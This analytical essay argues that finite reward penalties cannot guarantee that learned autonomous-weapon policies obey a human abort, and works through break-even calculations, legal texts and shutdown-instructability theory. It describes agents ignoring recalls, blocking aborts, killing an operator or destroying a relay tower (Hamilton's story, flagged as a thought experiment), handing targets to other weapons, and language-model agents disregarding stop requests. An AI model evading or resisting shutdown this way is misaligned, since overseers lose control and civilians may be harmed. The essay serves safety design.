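# Why finite reward penalties cannot guarantee that autonomous weapons obey an abort

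## How a learned weapon policy comes to weigh an abort against its mission

An autonomous weapon uses software to choose how it moves, and sometimes what it attacks, without a person steering it. An abort, or recall, is a valid human command to stop an attack or mission already under way, and the laws of war oblige commanders to cancel some attacks. The software can learn by trial and error from a score that adds points for completing the mission and subtracts points for ignoring an abort. If the deduction is fixed, software that learns to get the highest score will learn to ignore the abort on any mission worth more points than the deduction. Where mission values have a known ceiling, the deduction can be set above it to prevent this.

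### Reward, return and policy

The weapon's software is trained by reinforcement learning, which *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) compares with older ways of automating a fighter. A classical controller follows a formula, written by an engineer, that turns the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual state into a movement of the controls. In reinforcement learning, the engineer instead writes a reward function, which gives the software (the "agent") points and penalties for what it does. The agent learns for itself how to get a high score, and the result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

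The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. The policy must therefore be able to observe the abort command, because if its inputs are the same before and after the abort, no penalty, however harsh, can teach it to respond.

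The agent does not maximise the reward of the moment. It maximises the expected return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A γ close to 1 makes an agent give more weight to later rewards, but how far ahead those rewards still matter depends on how often the agent acts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated F-16 pilot trained with γ = 0.99. The parts that flew the aircraft made fifty decisions a second. At that rate, a reward one second ahead counts for about 60 per cent of its full value, and a reward ten seconds ahead for less than 1 per cent. An abort penalty shrinks in the same way if the scoring program applies it only at the end of a long flight.

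Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, shows how a score turns into behaviour. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, used it to train a cyber-defence agent for an unmanned ground vehicle. Q-learning keeps a table with a value for every pair of state and action. For an autonomous weapon, the table might have a row for "abort received, target ahead" and two columns, "obey" and "ignore". The agent tries both actions over many simulated flights. After each try, it moves the entry a little towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After training, the policy picks the action with the higher value. "Weighing" an abort against a mission means only this comparison, which doesn't require the software to understand what an abort is for. When there are too many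 states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

The developer then usually freezes the policy and installs it in the weapon. The penalty is applied only during training, so in flight it can affect the weapon's behavior only through what the policy has already learned.

Real reward functions have several terms, and a rule is usually added as one more. In the simulation that Pope and colleagues used, an aircraft that sank below 1,000 feet lost the match. The team wrote this into the reward as a penalty that starts at around 1,300 feet and levels off at 4 points per step. The top layer of their agent, which switched between flying styles, could earn up to about 5 points per step for keeping its nose on the opponent at a good distance. On those two numbers alone, the reward for a step of excellent shooting outweighs the penalty for a step of flying too low. The main deterrent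 was that sinking below 1,000 feet also ended the match, and with it all further reward. Ignoring an abort need not have that effect, so a weapon that flies on can still collect the reward for its mission.

### The best policy for a reward and the policy that training produces

An optimal policy has the highest achievable expected return. Most mathematical results about penalties concern optimal policies, but training produces only an approximation, which can perform well on average and still perform poorly in the situations that matter.

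Pope and colleagues found that policies trained with the same reward function differed in how often they broke an altitude rule, even though the function penalized breaking it. They tested thirteen versions of their agent in 300 matches each. Versions 9a and 9b had the same reward function, but 9a trained for five days and 9b for six. Version 9a lost three matches by breaking the altitude rule, and 9b lost none that way. Versions 11a and 11b also shared a reward function and differed by a day of training, but the count went the other way, from none for 11a to three for 11b. Ten of the thirteen versions lost at least one match by breaking the rule. The counts are small, and some opponents were good at forcing an agent low, so one cannot tell which breaches the reward made worthwhile and which were mistakes.

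Their algorithm also adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to keep the agent exploring. Under that objective, even the best possible policy gives some probability to actions that score worse.

A weapon can ignore an abort for two reasons. Ignoring it may earn more reward than obeying, in which case better training makes the weapon disobey more reliably. Or obeying may earn more reward, but training may have failed to teach the weapon to obey. Raising the penalty directly addresses the first problem. It may also help with the second, but is not guaranteed to.

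### An abort in flight

Suppose a weapon receives an abort on its way to a target, and its policy can either obey or continue the mission. Five symbols describe this choice.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Return from obeying the abort | 0 |
| M | Mission value: the reward for completing the mission | left open |
| s | Probability that the mission succeeds if the weapon carries on | 0.8 |
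| P | Finite penalty for ignoring the abort, whether or not the mission then succeeds | 100 |
| q | Probability that the penalty applies when the weapon ignores the abort | between 0 and 1 |

All rewards and penalties are counted from the moment the abort arrives and already include any discounting. Their units are arbitrary, since multiplying every amount by ten leaves the policy's choice unchanged. Their relative sizes determine a break-even mission value, above which ignoring the abort scores higher than obeying it.

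The probability q is included because a penalty affects the agent only if it is applied. If the simulator's scoring program misses one ignored abort in ten, q is 0.9, and the agent learns from the penalties it received, even if the specification called for more. M is a number in a reward function and may have little to do with what the mission is worth to anyone. A commander often calls off an attack because it is suddenly worth far less, for example because civilians have walked into view. Unless the reward function covers that case, M does not change. The abort is then the only sign the policy gets that anything has changed, so it is very important that M cannot outweigh it.

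### How far the example matches real systems

The best-documented military work is American. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials as a feasibility study for its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE). *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that eight companies entered agents in the simulated dogfighting tournament, which ended in 2020 when the winning agent beat an expert human pilot. Pope and colleagues' agent came second. In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a specially modified F-16, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

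The aircraft had made 21 test flights for ACE by September 2023, when it flew against a human-piloted F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) refers to "machine learning agents" without naming the method, so their use of reinforcement learning is only a plausible inference from the simulated contest. The same article quotes the Department of Defense as saying that the team trained and tested its agents for compliance with safety requirements "in advance of formal verification methods". The agents had passed the team's tests, but the team had not proved that they would always comply.

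By August 2026, an AI agent had controlled 27 intercepts over eight flights using a live infrared sensor, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The earlier X-62A agent did not have to rely on sensors because it received its opponent's position as data, a limitation Search raised in 2025. DARPA (2026) has also begun flying AI agents on F-16s converted from the standard operational model, and plans to use them for combat beyond visual range.

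Centaur is the clearest public case of an agent flying a combat aircraft whose makers say they trained it with reinforcement learning. Helsing (2025), the German defence company that built it, announced that Centaur had controlled a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June of that year. By the company's own account, Centaur learned by self-play, which means practising against copies of itself, and it manoeuvred the aircraft and gave fire commands to the pilot.

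None of these flights matches the example in the most important respect. Each of the crewed test programmes kept a safety pilot aboard who could take back the controls, with a switch on the converted F-16s, so the abort came from outside the policy. DefenseScoop reports that the pilots never had to take over during the X-62A dogfights, which reflects well on the flying but is little evidence that a learned policy would give up a valuable mission when told to. In the same article, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argues that people can supervise such systems but will lose if they try to intervene, because machines react so much faster. Anyone who accepts that will want to remove the pilot and the switch, and more will then depend on how the policy responds to a recall.

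The argument about penalties may not apply to drones already in combat, because a developer can build an attack drone without a reward function, by training a vision model on labelled images to pick out an object and writing the guidance rules by hand. Such a drone may still be impossible to recall. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a September 2026 commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, relays two reports from Ukraine. In one, a Ukrainian developer said that drones cut off from their communications link had gone on to find and attack targets with onboard AI. In the other, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was found to carry cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. How their makers trained either system is not public, but if the second had no such antenna,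 it could not have received an abort however it was trained.

The reward functions of fielded weapons are not public either, so the figures s = 0.8 and P = 100 are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A real reward would also spread its points over thousands of steps and several terms, as those from Pope and colleagues do; the ones in their final agent have four to six terms each. The trade-off between mission and abort would then be harder to calculate, but it would still exist.

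One theme of *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study of the risks to the US Department of Defense of adopting reinforcement learning, is how hard it is to get such a reward right. They found that larger applications need more training data, possibly more than the department can supply, that people are reluctant to trust decisions they cannot inspect, and that training is harder to define precisely for broader tasks. The literature offered fixes for individual problems but none for all the problems that a broad military application would probably have at once. They advised starting with small, narrow applications. They studied command and control at the level of whole operations, so their findings apply to weapons only by analogy. Although the right response to an abort is always to stop, the policy has to give that response in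 every situation the wider mission can lead it into, so this seemingly narrow task has the difficulties of a broad one.

### Four remedies

Designers who want more than a penalty they hope is large enough have four options. They can keep the penalty finite and show that it exceeds anything the mission can offer, which requires a ceiling on M and some assurance about q. They can make the penalty unbounded, either infinite or growing with the mission value. They can stop adding the penalty and the mission value together and give the abort lexicographic priority, so that any gain in abort compliance outranks every possible gain on the mission. Or they can leave the policy as it is and fit an interlock, a mechanism outside the policy that stops the weapon whatever the policy chooses.

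The first three change which policy is best, but each still relies on training to find it. An interlock does not depend on what the policy has learned, but it must receive the abort and be able to stop the weapon in the time left.

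## Stating the abort requirement so that disobedience can be recognised

Before choosing any of these remedies, a designer has to define what counts as ignoring an abort. The scoring program applies the penalty P according to this definition, and anyone who later checks whether the weapon obeys also needs it. Law and military policy give reasons for having an abort, but neither is precise enough to provide the definition.

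### What law and policy demand

The legal duty comes from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States is not a party to the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that customary law binds every state to a similar but slightly softer duty, under which each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

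The legal duty to cancel an attack falls on people, so a weapon that flies on after a recall has not itself broken the law. "Violation" here means a breach of a technical requirement. The weapon should also obey recalls that the legal duty does not cover, since a commander may recall it because of a ceasefire or a change of plan. The duty applies only once a reason to cancel becomes apparent, and if nobody is watching the target, such a reason can arise without anyone learning of it.

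American policy is set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that AFP's *‘A moral red line’* still gave as the American standard in November 2026. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the system's functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

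The department's ethical principles for AI also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. A weapon on its way to the right target is behaving as intended, so that principle does not clearly cover a recall due to a change of plan. None of these rules sets a time limit for obeying an abort.

### The United Nations text on deactivation

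The nearest thing to an international abort requirement comes from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, lists measures states should take to keep human judgement and control over lethal autonomous weapons. One is to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism that automatically destroys, deactivates or neutralises them.

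Because of the "and/or", a drone with no radio receiver and a timer that disarms it after forty minutes would meet the clause, although nobody could recall it before the timer ran out. The clause also gives no figure for "timely", and "should" makes the measure a recommendation.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The December definition of the weapon was a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. In the adopted report, the components need only be "operating together", and the combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without its operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari objects that the components that make up "the system" may then change from one moment to the next in a network of sensors, processors and weapons. If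 a commander aborts an attack by recalling one drone, the software that chose the target could pass that target to another, so a specification has to list every component that must stop.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft had required states to take the listed measures into account in design and development as well as in use. Of these deletions, the one covering design and development matters most for learned policies, because they acquire their response to a recall during development.

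It is less clear what happened to the deactivation clause. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty was still urging states to keep the clause on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, then in paragraph 36. The organisation's later account of what the text lost does not mention the clause, which is weak evidence that it survived. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and changes made at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The adopted report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the source to use for the clause's wording.

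Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is non-binding, so even an intact clause would not oblige any state to comply. Shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a weapon that could not be recalled during part of its flight could still conform to the text.

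The convention's review conference took up the report in November 2026. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity. For now, developers who need a precise abort requirement have to write their own.

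### A definition that a test can apply

A workable definition might be that a weapon violates the abort requirement if it receives a valid abort while it can still reach a safe state, and then either fails to reach that state within the time limit or leaves it without a new human order. Each term in this definition still needs to be specified.

| Term | What the specification must settle | What can happen if it does not |
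|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who may send an abort, and whose order prevails in a conflict | One officer recalls the weapon and another's earlier order sends it on |
| Authentication | How the weapon tells a genuine abort from a forged or garbled one | The weapon rejects genuine aborts and incurs no penalty |
| Time limit | The longest allowed time between receiving the abort and reaching the safe state | The weapon "complies" after it has struck |
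| Safe state | Where the weapon must be, and what it may still do there | The weapon turns back from its target and attacks something else |
| Release | Who may end the abort, and how | The weapon pauses for a second and resumes |
| Late abort | What the weapon must do when it can no longer reach the safe state | The weapon treats every difficult abort as too late |
| Lost link | What the weapon must do when it hears nothing | The recall lapses whenever an enemy jams the radio |

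A weapon that accepts a forged abort loses a mission, but one that rejects a genuine abort may kill the people the commander was trying to spare. This is a reason to make aborts easier to authenticate than orders to attack, though an enemy who learns to forge them could then abort every mission. In training, the scoring program should base the penalty on whether an authorised person actually sent the abort, not on whether the weapon accepted it as genuine. Otherwise, if the learned policy had any influence on that decision, it could avoid the penalty by classifying genuine aborts as forged.

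The safe state depends on the weapon. It might mean flying back to base, circling in an agreed area, or disarming and landing on empty ground. The specification must also state what the weapon may do on the way. In its statement, for example, Türkiye interprets a clause in paragraph 36 as leaving room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". A recalled weapon needs navigation to get home. But if it may also protect itself by firing on a radar that is tracking it, it can go on attacking after the recall without breaking any rule.

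### Aborts that come too late

Some aborts arrive too late for any policy to obey. Let R be the time the weapon needs to reach its safe state and E the time left before it strikes. The weapon can obey only if R is less than E. If it needs 6 seconds to turn away and receives the abort 15 seconds before impact, flying on is a violation. With 4 seconds left, it cannot reach the safe state, and it would be wrong to penalise it for failing to. The specification can still require it to do whatever reduces the harm most, such as disarming the warhead.

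This exemption creates a new problem, because the policy's own choices affect R and E. Suppose the weapon can make its 100-second approach in two ways. One leaves it beyond recall for the last 6 seconds and the other for the last 20. Both succeed with probability s = 0.8 if nothing interrupts them, and an abort is equally likely to arrive at any moment of the approach. Assume the policy obeys every abort it can obey. When an abort comes, it arrives too late with probability 0.06 on the first approach and 0.20 on the second, so the expected mission reward is:

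first approach: 0.06 × 0.8 × M = 0.048M

second approach: 0.20 × 0.8 × M = 0.16M

The approach that makes the weapon harder to recall earns over three times as much reward on these missions, and the policy commits no violation with either approach. Training would therefore push the policy towards the one that makes recall harder, and raising P would make no difference because the penalty never applies. The specification needs a separate limit on how long the weapon may make itself impossible to recall.

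### Lost links and missing receivers

Silence on a weapon's radio link can mean either that the commander has sent no abort or that an abort was jammed. One rule treats silence as an abort, so the weapon goes to its safe state after a set number of seconds without a signal. An enemy can then trigger an abort by jamming the link. The opposite rule keeps the last order in force, so an enemy who jams the link prevents the commander from recalling the weapon. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 took a middle course for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It barred a weapon that had lost its link from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

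The designer has to choose the rule before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once a drone is jammed, only the inputs made before launch remain relevant for legal liability. The same holds for obedience, because a weapon that has lost contact with its operators can follow only the human instructions it already carries.

The Ukrainian drones that reportedly kept attacking after losing their link fall under this rule. The Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is a different case because it may never have had a link. Besides the report of a missing antenna, Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that forensic analysis showed it flying with no links to an operator, and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, drawing on the *New York Times*, states that it could operate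 without components for remote piloting. These second-hand accounts apparently describe the same wreckage, so they should not count as independent confirmations. The differences between them also matter, because a drone with no equipment for remote piloting could still carry a small receiver for a single "stop" command.

According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, and it exploded near sheltering civilians after failing to clear a building. A commander who saw the civilians might have had a duty to cancel the attack, but could not have done so if the drone had no receiver.

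Under the definition above, such a drone commits no violation because it receives no aborts to ignore, and its compliance record would be perfect. The definition therefore needs a companion requirement that the weapon have a working abort channel for a specified fraction of its flight.

### Conduct that the definition leaves out

If the definition omits a form of disobedience, the probability q that the penalty applies to it is zero. The expected penalty, q × P, is then also zero, whether P is 100 or a million. Even an infinite penalty would have no effect, because the scoring program would never apply it.

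Lexicographic priority does not fix an incomplete definition of disobedience either. Suppose the scoring program records a violation only when a recalled weapon strikes the target itself. After an abort, one policy flies home. Another sends the target's position to a second weapon, which attacks, before flying home. Both policies have zero recorded violations, so they tie on the first objective and the mission reward decides between them. If that reward includes the second weapon's success, the policy that circumvented the abort ranks higher. Similarly, an interlock that only disables the recalled weapon's warhead does not stop a second weapon from acting on a message already sent.

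In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that shows how a rule against one act can push an agent towards another. The test he described never took place. After the story spread, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation.

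In the story, a drone earns points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator sometimes orders it not to attack. The drone kills the operator because those orders keep it from earning points. Its trainers then deduct points for killing the operator, so the drone destroys the communication tower that carries the orders.

The story is not evidence of how real drones behave, because it never happened. An agent could learn this behaviour in training only if the simulator let it attack the operator and the tower, and if it tried those attacks and scored higher as a result. The story is still a good test of the definition above, which fails to count either attack as disobedience. If the weapon kills the operator, no abort is sent, and if it destroys the tower, the abort never arrives, so the weapon never receives a valid abort that it could ignore. The specification must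 also forbid the weapon from doing anything that makes a valid abort less likely to be sent or received.

### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a fuller definition that covers both of the drone's tricks. In its model, the agent first makes a decision that may influence the human. The human then makes a request H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The agent then makes a second decision, after which S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents it has created have shut down. U is the value of the whole outcome to the human, with 0 as neutral. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

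The first is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means that the condition is evaluated as if a shutdown had been requested, even if the agent has made such a request unlikely. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which requires only that the agent never keeps running after a request that actually occurs, so an agent can meet it by making sure that nobody ever asks.

The second condition is that the agent ensures the human's *vigilance*. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, shutting down has a higher expected value than letting the agent continue, and may also ask at other times. The third is *caution*, which requires that shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least 0. Without it, an agent could make stopping it so harmful that a vigilant human would never ask. A weapon that falls on whatever lies beneath it when switched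 off might fail this condition, so caution corresponds roughly to choosing a safe state.

The two tricks in Hamilton's story breach different conditions. Destroying the tower breaches obedience, provided H records what the operator ordered and not what the drone heard. Killing the operator breaches vigilance, because a dead operator cannot ask for a shutdown when one is needed. It need not breach obedience, since the drone might well have obeyed an order if one had come.

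Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent has an expected value to the human of at least 0. When stopping is better than continuing, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and the caution requirement means that always shutting down has a value of at least 0.

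The guarantee depends on whose value U measures. If it is the commander's, civilians near the target matter only as much as the commander values them. The definition also requires close supervision, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge is a drawback. A human who can see nothing can still be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, but for a weapon that flies out of sight, this could mean recalling every mission.

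They contrast their definition with *corrigibility*, an earlier and less formal idea of an agent that tolerates correction and does not try to manipulate or deceive the people correcting it. Corrigibility is partly about what the agent intends, whereas shutdown instructability concerns only the agent's actions and their consequences, so an assessor can test for it without looking inside the policy. This makes it a better basis for a specification, but the assessor also has to model the human, because the same weapon may be shutdown instructable with one operator and not with another.

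A weapon specification would have to add a deadline, since S = 0 does not set one. It would also have to state whether aborts are counted when the commander sends them or when the weapon receives them. Counting every abort sent shows how far a commander can rely on a recall, but it treats each jammed or lost message as a failure even when the policy did not cause it. The count of aborts received shows how often the policy disobeys, which is the figure that a change to the reward can improve.

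## Calculating when ignoring an abort pays

Once a specification defines ignoring an abort, the reward function determines on which missions ignoring one scores higher than obeying it. Suppose a weapon receives a valid abort in time to obey it. As before, obeying returns A.

### The break-even mission value

A weapon that flies on gains the mission value M with probability s and loses the penalty P with probability q, so its expected return is sM − qP. Ignoring the abort scores higher than obeying it when

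sM − qP > A

Adding qP to both sides and dividing by s gives

M > (A + qP) / s

The right-hand side is the break-even mission value. With A = 0, P = 100, s = 0.8 and q = 1, it is 125. On a mission worth 100, continuing scores 80 − 100 = −20, less than the 0 for obeying, so the best policy abandons the mission. On a mission worth 200, continuing scores 160 − 100 = 60, so the best policy ignores the abort. The best policy switches abruptly at 125, so it obeys every such abort on a mission worth 124 and ignores every one on a mission worth 126.

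A is not always 0, because many reward functions also subtract points for failing the mission. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025), a reliability engineering paper, assigns one cost to not completing a mission and another to the system itself failing. Its "abort" is the system's own decision to cut a mission short, so the system is meant to weigh the two costs. In a weapon that must obey recalls, the same penalty for an unfinished mission would encourage disobedience. If failure loses 40 points, obeying always loses them, while flying on loses them only one time in five. The break-even value drops from 125 to 85, which has the same effect as making the mission worth 40 points more.

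Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. For nine published reward functions, they could compare the return from leaving the car parked with the return from a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They also looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked score the same:

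return when parked = p × return on arrival + (1 − p) × return after a crash

Such a p exists if we accept the continuity axiom, the assumption in utility theory that every outcome, however bad, can be offset at some probability. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would manage. The most cautious would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated those drivers do. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety, but the others show how easily a penalty that looks severe can be far too small. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

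### How the threshold gets crossed later

Suppose a team sets the penalty P at 100 when no mission is worth more than 100. The break-even value is 125, so the team has a margin of at least 25. Several later changes can eliminate that margin even if the penalty stays the same.

The simplest change is a more valuable target. If the team adds a type of target worth 200 and retrains the policy, ignoring an abort on those missions earns more reward than obeying it. A frozen policy can have the same problem in flight if it takes an estimate of the target's value as an input. The estimate may be higher than any value in training, and nobody will have tested whether the policy obeys an abort at that value.

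The reward function may also add up rewards from several targets. If a weapon can attack three targets worth 50 each, one recall cancels all three attacks, but the scoring program may deduct P only once. Flying on then scores 0.8 × 150 − 100 = 20, although each target is worth far less than the break-even value of 125. Only rewards that depend on the weapon's response to the abort affect the comparison. If a second drone will destroy its own target either way, a shared team reward for that target adds the same amount to both options.

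If the scoring program catches only half of all ignored aborts, q is 0.5 and the break-even value falls to 62.5. Doubling P would restore it to 125, because an optimal policy depends on q and P only through their product. In training, a larger penalty may not make up for rarer detection, because the agent has to receive the penalty to learn from it. A penalty of 100,000 that applies once in a thousand violations has the same expected size as a certain penalty of 100, but an agent that ignores 500 aborts in training has about a 61 per cent chance of never receiving it.

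Discounting weakens a delayed penalty. Suppose the mission reward comes immediately and the penalty of 100 comes 100 steps later, with γ = 0.99 and q = 1. The penalty then counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6 points, and the break-even value falls to about 46. Pope and colleagues used fifty decisions a second in their simulated F-16, a rate at which 100 steps take only two seconds.

Applying the penalty immediately avoids this, but discounting still makes obedience depend on when the abort arrives, because the mission reward is discounted less as the weapon nears its target. With an immediate penalty and a mission reward of 200 on impact, the best policy obeys an abort that arrives 47 or more steps before impact and ignores one that arrives later, even if the weapon could still turn away. A test that sends aborts only early in the flight would miss this disobedience.

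### Doubt about whether the abort is genuine

A policy may also be unable to tell a genuine abort from a forged one. Suppose 30 per cent of the abort messages in training are such forgeries, and the scoring program correctly penalises the weapon only for ignoring genuine ones. Ignoring a message then incurs the penalty 70 per cent of the time, and the break-even value falls from 125 to 87.5. If the scoring program also misses half the violations and applies the penalty 100 steps late, the break-even value falls to about 16.

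Experiments on language-model agents give some evidence that this kind of doubt affects behaviour, although nobody trained those agents on the reward described here. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of software tasks and observed how seven current models responded. On a set of command-line tasks, the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 47.5 per cent of plain-text requests. The figure fell to 11.7 per cent when the researchers told the models which operator to trust and let them check the request's signature.

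Making a model more likely to stop does not fully solve the problem, because it may then stop for anyone. Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files that the models read while working, and did not offer a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, and Qwen stopped for none.

Authentication also leaves the trade-off between M and P in place. When the seven models could check signatures, they together failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests, depending on the type of task. In the tests based on real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished it. Biyani and colleagues warn that these stated reasons do not establish what caused the behaviour.

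### The incentive to prevent an abort

The break-even value applies to a weapon that has already received an abort. Even a policy that obeys aborts earns more reward when none arrives. Suppose a mission worth 100 has an expected reward of 80 if nobody interrupts it and 0 if the weapon obeys an abort. If an abort comes on one mission in five, the average reward is 64. Blocking every abort would raise the average to 80, so the policy that maximizes reward would block them if doing so reduced the reward by less than 16 points.

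Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. If an agent prefers the outcome it expects when its shutdown button is left alone to the one it expects when the button is pressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing when it can. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what results and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad doubts that such theorems show much about existential risk without further assumptions, and points out that some natural replies reject Thornley's assumption about interference. A weapon designer who penalises interference with aborts as well as disobedience also rejects it.

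That second penalty has to rise with the first. If a mission's reward is 1,000 and P is 100, the policy ignores aborts anyway, so blocking them only spares it a penalty of 100 on one mission in five, an average gain of 20. If P rises to 1,000, the policy starts to obey and loses an expected 800 points of mission reward with each abort. Blocking aborts then gains it 160 on average, eight times as much as before.

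### Why only the ratio counts

Because multiplying every reward and penalty by the same number leaves the policy's choices unchanged, the size of P means nothing without the size of M. When A is 0, the condition for ignoring the abort can be written as

M / P > q / s

With q = 1 and s = 0.8, ignoring an abort yields more expected reward whenever the mission is worth more than 1.25 times the penalty. If a developer reports only that the penalty is a million, an assessor therefore cannot tell whether the weapon would gain by ignoring an abort without also knowing the mission values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the general problem that different reward functions can be interchangeable for a given purpose.

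Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a related criticism of fixed penalties throughout deep learning. They argue that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own. It sets a trade-off between performance and a requirement, and the resulting level of compliance is a by-product. They accept penalties for soft preferences but object to them for non-negotiable requirements, partly because someone can relax a requirement by lowering the coefficient and present the change as routine tuning. An abort penalty can be weakened less visibly, by raising the rewards it is weighed against. If the engineers responsible for mission performance raise every target's reward by half, a mission worth 100 becomes worth 150 and crosses the break-even value, even though the abort code hasn't changed.

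Rescaling is harmless only if it applies equally to all rewards and penalties. Some training programs clip each reward to a fixed range to keep learning stable. If the range runs from −100 to 100, an abort penalty of 1,000 shrinks to 100. Three rewards of 50 that arrive at different steps are unchanged, and their total of 150 outweighs the clipped penalty.

### What "cannot guarantee" means

The derivation supports one claim about finite penalties and is easily mistaken for support of a stronger one. The claim it supports, provided that s is above 0 and M has no ceiling, is:

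For every finite penalty P, there is a mission value M at which ignoring the abort scores higher.

Someone who chooses a penalty of a million has only moved the break-even value to 1.25 million. The stronger claim reverses the order:

There is a mission value M at which ignoring the abort scores higher, whatever the finite penalty P.

Whenever q, the chance of detecting a violation, is above 0, a large enough finite penalty makes obeying the better choice for any given mission. For a mission worth 200, the penalty must exceed 160 if detection is certain, or 320 if the scoring program catches half the violations. But if mission values have no upper limit, no single finite penalty is enough for every mission, just as no whole number is larger than all the others.

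A fixed finite penalty P cannot guarantee obedience if M has no ceiling or q has no floor above zero, because disobedience may then score higher on some mission. A finite penalty can still work for a weapon whose mission values are bounded, and there are theorems that give conditions under which one is enough. In this two-option example, knowing the ceiling on M is enough to set a sufficient penalty, but harder problems need more. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties typically reproduce a constraint exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity. Certain non-smooth penalties can do so with finite coefficients, under further conditions.

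The derivation also does not predict how often a real weapon would disobey. The frequency depends on how many of its missions exceed the break-even value and how close training has brought it to the optimal policy.

### Fines as prices

Economists use much the same inequality to explain crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. For an offence that brings an income of Y and carries a fine of f, with a probability p of conviction, the expected utility is

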